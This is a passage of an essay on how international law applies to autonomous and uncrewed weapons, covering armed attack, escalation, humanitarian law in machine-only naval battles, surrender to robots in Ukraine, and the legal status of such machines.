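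Some lawyers think an armed attack requires hostile intent. They can cite *Oil Platforms*, in which the court gave weight to the lack of proof that Iran had aimed a missile or laid a mine specifically to hit American ships. In *Nicaragua*, the court found it hard to classify some border incursions because it knew little about their circumstances and motives.

Others look only at the effects. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, considers a spying operation that unexpectedly does severe damage to another state. Most of its experts thought the lack of intention made no difference to whether it was an armed attack. Software that does more than its makers wanted closely resembles a faulty weapon. This view also has a practical reason behind it, since a government under fire can't inspect the attacker's code and would find it hard to tell its citizens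 that they must not defend themselves until they know why the missiles are coming.

The disagreement matters less once the requirement of necessity is applied. If a weapon fires once by mistake and its owner shuts it down and says so, there is no further attack to stop, and striking back would only be retaliation. If the weapon keeps firing, the victim may have to destroy it, whatever the cause. Attacking the owner's other forces would be much harder to justify, unless the owner refused to help or the victim had good reason to think the owner was lying about the fault.

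On 9 March 2022 an unarmed Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed, killing nobody. India took two days to say publicly that it had launched the missile by accident. Pakistan protested and demanded a joint investigation but did not retaliate, and India later dismissed three air force officers. The missile was not an autonomous weapon, and Pakistan might have responded very differently if a live warhead had hit a city. India's explanation was also easier to believe because there was only one missile, whereas an accidental attack by a swarm would look exactly like a deliberate one.

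### More clashes and milder replies

In *The Remote Revolution* (2025), Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make conflicts more frequent but less likely to escalate. Whether that means more wars or fewer depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose two rivals have 10 clashes a year involving crewed aircraft, and each clash has a 20 per cent chance of leading to a wider conflict. They can expect 10 × 0.2 = 2 wider conflicts a year. If drones reduce the chance to 5 per cent, the rivals could have up to 40 clashes a year before they expected more than two wider conflicts. These numbers are invented. In the war games, officers chose milder responses to a lost drone, but the games can't be used to estimate how many more drones a government will send or how often a real crisis would have spread.

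The main statistical work so far on armed drones is about why countries acquire them, and it doesn't establish whether having them makes a country more warlike. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2022), in *Who's prone to drone*, followed the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019 and found that countries acquire them only partly because of security threats such as terrorism, and that the type of government matters too.

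Governments that expect to fight have more reason to buy drones, so a simple comparison of countries with and without them would mislead. A better study would compare each country's disputes before and after it acquired drones with those of similarly threatened countries that had none. It would have to count small strikes as well as wars, or it would miss most of what Lin-Greenberg predicts.

Expert opinion has changed with events. In 2016 three researchers, in a paper summarised by R&D World, thought the drones of the time were unlikely to affect wars between states much. Al Majalla's *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics* argues that cheap drones have since made such wars tempting, and points to Libya, Syria, Ukraine and Nagorno-Karabakh, which Azerbaijan partly recaptured from Armenian forces in 2020. Azerbaijan's drones were very effective, but nearly 3,000 of its soldiers died in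 that war. If drones encouraged Azerbaijan to attack, they probably did so by making victory more likely rather than by making the war safe for its troops.

These cases also provide little evidence of how governments respond when machines kill people. The governments that had to respond in 2015 and 2019 showed restraint because they had lost only equipment. That reason would not apply if a drone killed a country's citizens, such as an Iranian or Turkish border patrol, however safe the drone's operator was.

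Autonomy could weaken the restraint further. When a remotely piloted drone comes under fire, it does not respond until its operator or a commander decides how. In 2019 that decision reached President Trump, who had time to ask how many people would die and changed his mind about the response within one evening. An autonomous weapon with permission to return fire might respond to a shot at an empty vehicle as it would to a shot at a crewed one. Someone would have to decide beforehand how much force the loss of a machine justifies.

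## What humanitarian law requires when machines fight machines

An autonomous weapon that returns fire by itself may be shooting at another autonomous weapon. A hypothetical case shows that a good deal of international humanitarian law (IHL) still applies when no people are in the battle, even though most of IHL protects people.

Suppose States A and B both claim a stretch of sea 300 kilometres from the nearest coast. A patrols it with 40 armed vessels and B with 30. All of them choose their own targets and none has anyone aboard. The fleets meet and start sinking each other. The nearest people are the crew of a container ship just over the horizon.

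### Whether there is an armed conflict

IHL applies only in an armed conflict. The drafters of the Geneva Conventions chose this term instead of "war" because a state can always pretend that its hostile act is only a police action or self-defence, according to the Red Cross commentary quoted in *The characterization of remote warfare under international humanitarian law* (Cullen, 2017). The Conventions therefore apply once fighting starts, whether or not anyone has declared war.

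Almost any use of force between states counts as an armed conflict. In its 1995 *Tadić* decision, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an armed conflict exists "whenever there is a resort to armed force between ...". The Red Cross commentary, quoted in *Whose Armed Conflict?*, sets no minimum intensity and counts force by one side even if the other cannot respond. On this view, A and B are in an armed conflict from the first shot. A minority of lawyers require some intensity between states too, but a battle of 70 vessels would probably satisfy them.

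William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer, suggests that hostilities in which machines target one another might no longer be "warfare" in the traditional sense. Cullen responds with the general rule that a treaty's meaning depends partly on its object and purpose, which for the Geneva Conventions is to protect the victims of war. He would decide case by case, but he points out that a battle without direct casualties can still drive people from their homes or damage a nuclear power station, and that the law also protects cultural property and the natural environment. Cullen is more cautious than he needs to be about a case like A and B. The *Tadić* test requires armed force between states, and a missile that sinks a naval vessel is armed force even if the vessel is empty.

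Recognising the conflict also puts people in danger. Pearlstein's *Armed Conflict at the Threshold?* describes the classification as an on/off switch: in an armed conflict, a state may kill as a first resort, without waiting for an immediate threat. When A sinks one uncrewed vessel, every ordinary soldier on both sides therefore becomes a lawful target under IHL, including a conscript asleep in barracks 2,000 kilometres away. The UN Charter still limits how much force either state may use, and the conscript gains the right to prisoner-of-war treatment if captured.

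### What counts as an attack

Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in ...". This differs from an armed attack under the Charter, and it doesn't require a human victim. Firing a torpedo at an empty vessel is an attack, but jamming its radio for ten minutes is not. Breaking into its software and burning out the engine probably is, since most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought a cyber operation counted as an attack if the owner had to replace physical parts.

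These provisions of the Protocol mainly cover fighting at sea that may affect civilians on land. Customary naval law covers the rest. The *San Remo Manual* of 1994, a non-binding text written by a group of experts, sets out very similar rules.

A's vessels may also have no right to attack anything. Traditionally, only warships may attack at sea, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as having a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. Some lawyers think a crew ashore is enough, and others would treat a small robot boat as equipment, like a torpedo. Hughes (2020), in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, reports the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's view that the law of the sea could apply to autonomous vessels much as it does to conventional ones. This view is hardest to sustain for the definition of a warship, because A's vessels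 have no crew even ashore, only people who launched them.

### Distinction and proportionality without people

The two fleets are military objectives by nature, so each may sink the other's vessels. The principle of distinction still protects civilian objects, including an uncrewed research drone measuring water temperature nearby. Hughes suggests that developers load only military objects into a weapon's target library, so that the weapon cannot select anything else. This works as long as the weapon identifies objects correctly, but a fishing boat converted for military use may look the same on radar as one still used for fishing.

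*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics who think autonomous weapons can't comply with distinction misunderstand the principle and define the weapons too broadly. That argument is easier to make for the open sea, where there are few civilians and the targets are metal.

*In bello* proportionality concerns only civilian harm, so neither side has to count the other's lost vessels. Both have to count harm to anything civilian nearby, such as a telecommunications cable on the seabed. Suppose the battle covers a square 20 kilometres on each side, a cable runs straight across it, and a sinking wreck will break the cable if it lands within 50 metres. The danger strip is 20 × 0.1 = 2 square kilometres out of 400, so a wreck that sinks at a random point has a 0.5 per cent chance of landing in it. If 30 vessels sink, the chance of at least one break is 1 − 0.995³⁰,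 or about 14 per cent. That risk may not matter much if the cable is one of six serving a large country, but if it is the only link to an island and its hospital, the risk is a serious one for the commander to weigh in sending the fleet there.

### Neutral ships and the sea itself

The *San Remo Manual* tells states at war to take care not to damage cables and pipelines that don't exclusively serve one of them. If these states fight in another state's economic zone, they must also have due regard for that state's rights there, such as its rights over fisheries and oil platforms.

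The container ship belongs to a neutral country. A may not attack it unless it gives up its protection, such as by helping B's forces or by carrying contraband and clearly refusing to stop after a warning. Navies have traditionally settled suspicions about cargo by boarding and searching the ship. A robot vessel can't do that, although it could order the ship into port. If the captain ignores the order because it came by radio from an empty boat, the vessel's software has to classify the response as either a clear refusal or the result of a reasonable suspicion of a hoax.

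Fighting in a neutral state's territorial waters is forbidden, so a damaged robot boat that drifts into them with its weapons still active is a problem. A Hague Convention of 1907 addresses a similar problem by requiring floating contact mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their user's control, and torpedoes to become harmless if they miss. The convention doesn't mention robot boats, but the same precaution would suit them, and it shows that the law already covers some unattended weapons.

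Additional Protocol I sets a high threshold for environmental damage, prohibiting it only when it is "widespread, long-term and severe", with all three conditions met. Fuel leaking from thirty wrecks would be unlikely to meet that threshold, but Hughes says an attack on a supertanker could. He adds that the United States rejects the equivalent customary rule.

| Rule | In the battle between A and B |
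|---|---|
| Distinction | Still protects civilian objects, even empty ones |
| *In bello* proportionality | Covers harm to civilians and civilian objects outside the fleets |
| Neutral waters and shipping | Applies in full |
| Protection of the environment | Applies, with a high threshold |
| Ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering | Has nobody to protect |
| Sparing those who surrender or are wounded | Has nobody to protect |
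| Rescue of the shipwrecked | Has nobody to protect |
| Treatment of prisoners | Has nobody to protect |

The rules in the last four rows remain in force. If B has put a technician aboard one vessel to repair its radar, all of them apply again, and A's machines have to operate around a person their designers did not expect.

### When the opponent is an armed group

Suppose A is instead fighting an armed group that has acquired its own robot boats. Fighting between a state and a group, or between groups, can amount to a non-international armed conflict, but *Tadić* applies a stricter test. The armed violence must be protracted, and the group must be organised. These requirements of intensity and organisation separate war from riots and crime, which are police matters.

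Courts judge the intensity of fighting by signs such as how long the clashes last, how far they spread, what weapons the sides use, how many civilians flee, whether roads close, how much the fighting destroys and how many people it kills. None of these is essential, but casualties are useful evidence because heavy losses over weeks suggest that the police can no longer cope and that the state needs its army.

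*Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Threshold of Non-International Armed Conflict* (Radin and Coats, 2016) examines how this test would be affected if armed groups relied heavily on autonomous weapons. Radin and Coats expect the larger effect to be on organisation. Machines need no food, pay or barracks, and a few people can direct many of them, so a group could manage with a much simpler command structure. They don't think this disqualifies the group, because the requirement is mainly meant to ensure that a group can obey IHL, and a simple structure may even make that easier.

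They are less sure about a group of five people whose machines cause as much violence as an army. Five people can obey the law, but the law also requires a collective body that can be a party to the conflict, and its drafters probably did not have five people in mind. If five are enough, organisation hardly matters and the test depends on intensity alone. Hughes considers a single person with such machines, and thinks the fighting could then be as intense as a war without legally being an armed conflict. If the state declared an armed conflict anyway, that would make it possible to treat terrorists in general as military targets, when most should be tried as criminals.

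A group could also fail the test by losing control of its weapons. If it routinely released machines that it could not redirect and that could not adapt to new circumstances, it might no longer be able to comply with IHL. Radin and Coats stress that this loss of control would have to be pervasive. A few careless launches would violate the law but would not show that the group was incapable of following it.

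It is unclear how much a destroyed machine should count toward the intensity threshold. Suppose A and the group lose 300 small boats in a month and nobody dies. If courts give machines less weight than lives, this violence may never reach the threshold, however much it destroys. If they give them equal weight, a clash between cheap, replaceable objects could trigger rules that let A kill people for belonging to the group. Radin and Coats do not choose between these approaches, though they note that human life has the highest value under IHL.

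Casualties may be best understood as evidence that the police have lost control. If A's coastguard can deal with the boats and arrest their owners, the law of war is not needed, even if the wreckage fills a harbour. But if the boats have driven off the coastguard and closed a strait for a month, the police have plainly lost control, although nobody has died. A court could reach either conclusion from the other signs on its list, without deciding how many lost boats count as one death.

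### Phillips's worry about losing protection

Fighting between states brings IHL into force, with or without proper authority. In such cases, Phillips is therefore wrong to fear that if a machine starts the fighting without any decision by its government, there may be no armed conflict in law and people would lose the protection IHL normally gives them.

The worry is more serious in Phillips's own example, where the target is an armed group abroad. A single strike might not be intense enough for humanitarian law to apply. Human rights law would then be the main protection, and in principle it is stricter, allowing lethal force only when absolutely necessary to protect life. But human rights treaties bind a state only towards people within its jurisdiction, which courts have usually tied to physical control over a place or a person. A state whose machine kills someone in a distant country,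 with none of its soldiers nearby, can argue that it controlled neither. The UN Human Rights Committee took a wider view in 2018, extending the right to life to people abroad whom a state's military activities affect directly and foreseeably. If states reject that view, the victims of a brief strike by machines could be left without protection under either body of law.

### When people face the machines

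IHL forbids attacks on people who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight). They include anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender and anyone too wounded or sick to defend themselves, provided that they do nothing hostile and don't try to escape. The rule applies when the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, that a person is *hors de combat*.

A machine may be able to detect raised hands or a white flag, but a 2016 UN expert meeting described by Cullen found it unclear how anyone could program a weapon to recognise surrender, and noted that people might change their behaviour to confuse it. Wounds are harder because, as Hughes points out, the software must recognise an injury and also judge that it is incapacitating, since a soldier with a bleeding arm may still be firing. The machine must also not shoot at aircrew parachuting from a stricken plane, although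 paratroopers are lawful targets. Hughes proposes that weapons hold fire on parachutists unless a commander expects an airborne assault.

Reducing the number of surrendering soldiers a machine attacks can increase the number of active fighters it spares. Suppose a machine meets 1,000 soldiers, 20 of whom are surrendering. If it recognises 95 per cent of surrenders, it will attack one person it should have spared. If it also wrongly classifies 2 per cent of the other 980 as surrendering, it will spare about 20 who are still fighting, so roughly half the people it spares will be a threat. A commander who has lost troops to them will be tempted to make the machine require stronger evidence of surrender, and it will then kill more people who are surrendering.

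Hughes argues that a commander who chooses a machine unable to recognise surrender can still break the rule. Such a machine might seem to comply, because the rule covers people whom the attacker should recognise. But the commander breaks the rule if another weapon, or the same weapon with an operator watching, could have done the job and spared those people. Hughes would accept the machine only if no better system was available, which still gives considerable latitude to an army that never buys a better one.

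An army that captures people it can't evacuate must release them and take feasible precautions for their safety. For soldiers who surrender to a machine, Hughes suggests that the weapon could carry a survival pack to leave with them, or report their position to a humanitarian organisation. If the weapon has no communications link, he suggests limiting it to one attack on each target, partly so that it doesn't fire again at people it has just wounded.

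### Surrenders and robot assaults in Ukraine

Soldiers were surrendering to machines long before anyone had settled these questions. Hughes mentions that several Iraqi troops surrendered to an American drone in the 1991 Gulf War. The drone was unarmed, but it was spotting targets for a battleship's guns.

In late 2022 a Ukrainian government project called I Want to Live published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to surrender to a quadcopter. The following May, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut used gestures to plead with the Ukrainian operators of a drone that was attacking him. They decided to spare him and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, which led him to their lines.

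Assaults without infantry came later. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, with only ground robots and flying drones. In July 2025 the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade said it had captured a position in the same region this way. After one explosive robot hit a dugout and another approached, the Russians inside held up a piece of cardboard to say they were surrendering, and a drone guided them out. In January 2026 the Ukrainian manufacturer DevDroid published footage of three Russian soldiers surrendering to a ground robot armed with a machine gun. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that uncrewed systems had taken an enemy position by themselves for the first time in the war, and that the Russians there had surrendered. He may have been referring to the July 2025 operation, which resembles his description.

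As far as public accounts show, people controlled the machines in all these cases. The cases are evidence that a person looking through a camera can recognise a surrender, even an improvised one. Software trained on raised hands might not have identified the cardboard as a sign of surrender. The sample is also skewed, because armies publicise the surrenders that succeed.

### Weapon or fighter

A machine that accepts a surrender is doing a soldier's job, which raises the question of its legal status. Liu (2012), in *Categorization and legality of autonomous and remote weapons systems*, places such machines between "weapon" and "combatant". A bullet does harm directly, whereas these machines carry other weapons and may decide when to use them. Liu thinks that regulating them simply as weapons is inadequate, but he does not propose treating them as combatants, because the consequences for international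 humanitarian law would be too profound.

Hughes rejects the combatant label for machines. Additional Protocol I defines combatants as members of armed forces that have a responsible command and an internal disciplinary system, and nobody can discipline a machine. He classifies the machine as a weapon system, meaning a weapon together with everything needed to use it.

If he is right, Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state to review the machine before using it and determine whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. Hughes reports that most of the states with this duty don't carry out reviews. Liu worries about reviewers who examine each part separately. He quotes Noel Sharkey's account of the Predator drone, which American military lawyers first approved for surveillance. When the military added Hellfire missiles, the lawyers said no new review was necessary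 because both the drone and the missile had already passed. A's vessels could pass review in the same way if reviewers approved the hull, the missile and the radar but never tested the software that connects them.

Treating the machine as a fighter would have stranger results. A captured robot would be a prisoner of war, and a disabled one would have to be spared. The 300 boats lost in the fighting with the armed group would look more like casualties, making it easier to conclude that an armed conflict exists and so to justify targeting people. Hughes warns that if the robot could also bear legal responsibility, it might shield the people who caused its unlawful acts.

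He proposes instead that the machine is a legal agent, acting for those who control it. These are the politicians who decide to fight with it, the officials who approve it, the developers who program it and the commanders who use it. Soldiers are not agents in this strict sense because they must refuse orders they believe to be unlawful, while a machine follows its instructions and cannot question them. The machine, as an agent, bears no responsibility, so each group must obey the law in its own part of the work and answer for what the machine does as a result.

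This depends on those people having real control. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, argues that larger and faster swarms will leave people as "programmers of the law" at best, which he considers a poor substitute for reasoning through a situation as it develops. He wants designers to slow the weapons down enough for people to apply the law while they operate. A navy would be reluctant to do this in a fleet battle, because the slower side would lose. It would have less reason to object if the vessels slowed down only when they detected a ship they couldn't identify.

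### Why the battle would not stay between machines

In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out a simple model of combat in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit and both sides shoot equally well. If the larger side fights until the smaller has nothing left, the number of survivors is the square root of the difference between the squares of the two starting numbers. A's modest advantage in numbers therefore leaves it with about 26 armed vessels (√(40² − 30²) = √700) and B with none.

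B must now choose between capitulating and putting its people in danger, as Roff foresees for a state whose robots fail. It could send crewed warships, or it could attack the factory that builds A's vessels and the base that launches them. The factory and the base are lawful targets, but people work there. B might accept defeat over an empty stretch of sea, as it might accept an arbitrator's ruling, but it is very unlikely to do so if the 26 vessels then head for its coast.

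In Ukraine, interceptor drones already destroy large numbers of Russian attack drones in the air, and neither kind carries a pilot. But many of the attack drones are headed for cities and power stations, and the ones that get through kill people.

States therefore have to prepare to meet their legal duties to people before any people are involved in the fighting. If B sends crewed ships the next day, the Second Geneva Convention requires A to take all possible measures after each engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked. Vessels designed only to sink other machines may be unable to recognise a life raft or carry survivors. A would need to have planned for rescue when it ordered the vessels, either by giving them rafts to drop and a means of reporting survivors' positions, or by keeping a rescue ship within reach.
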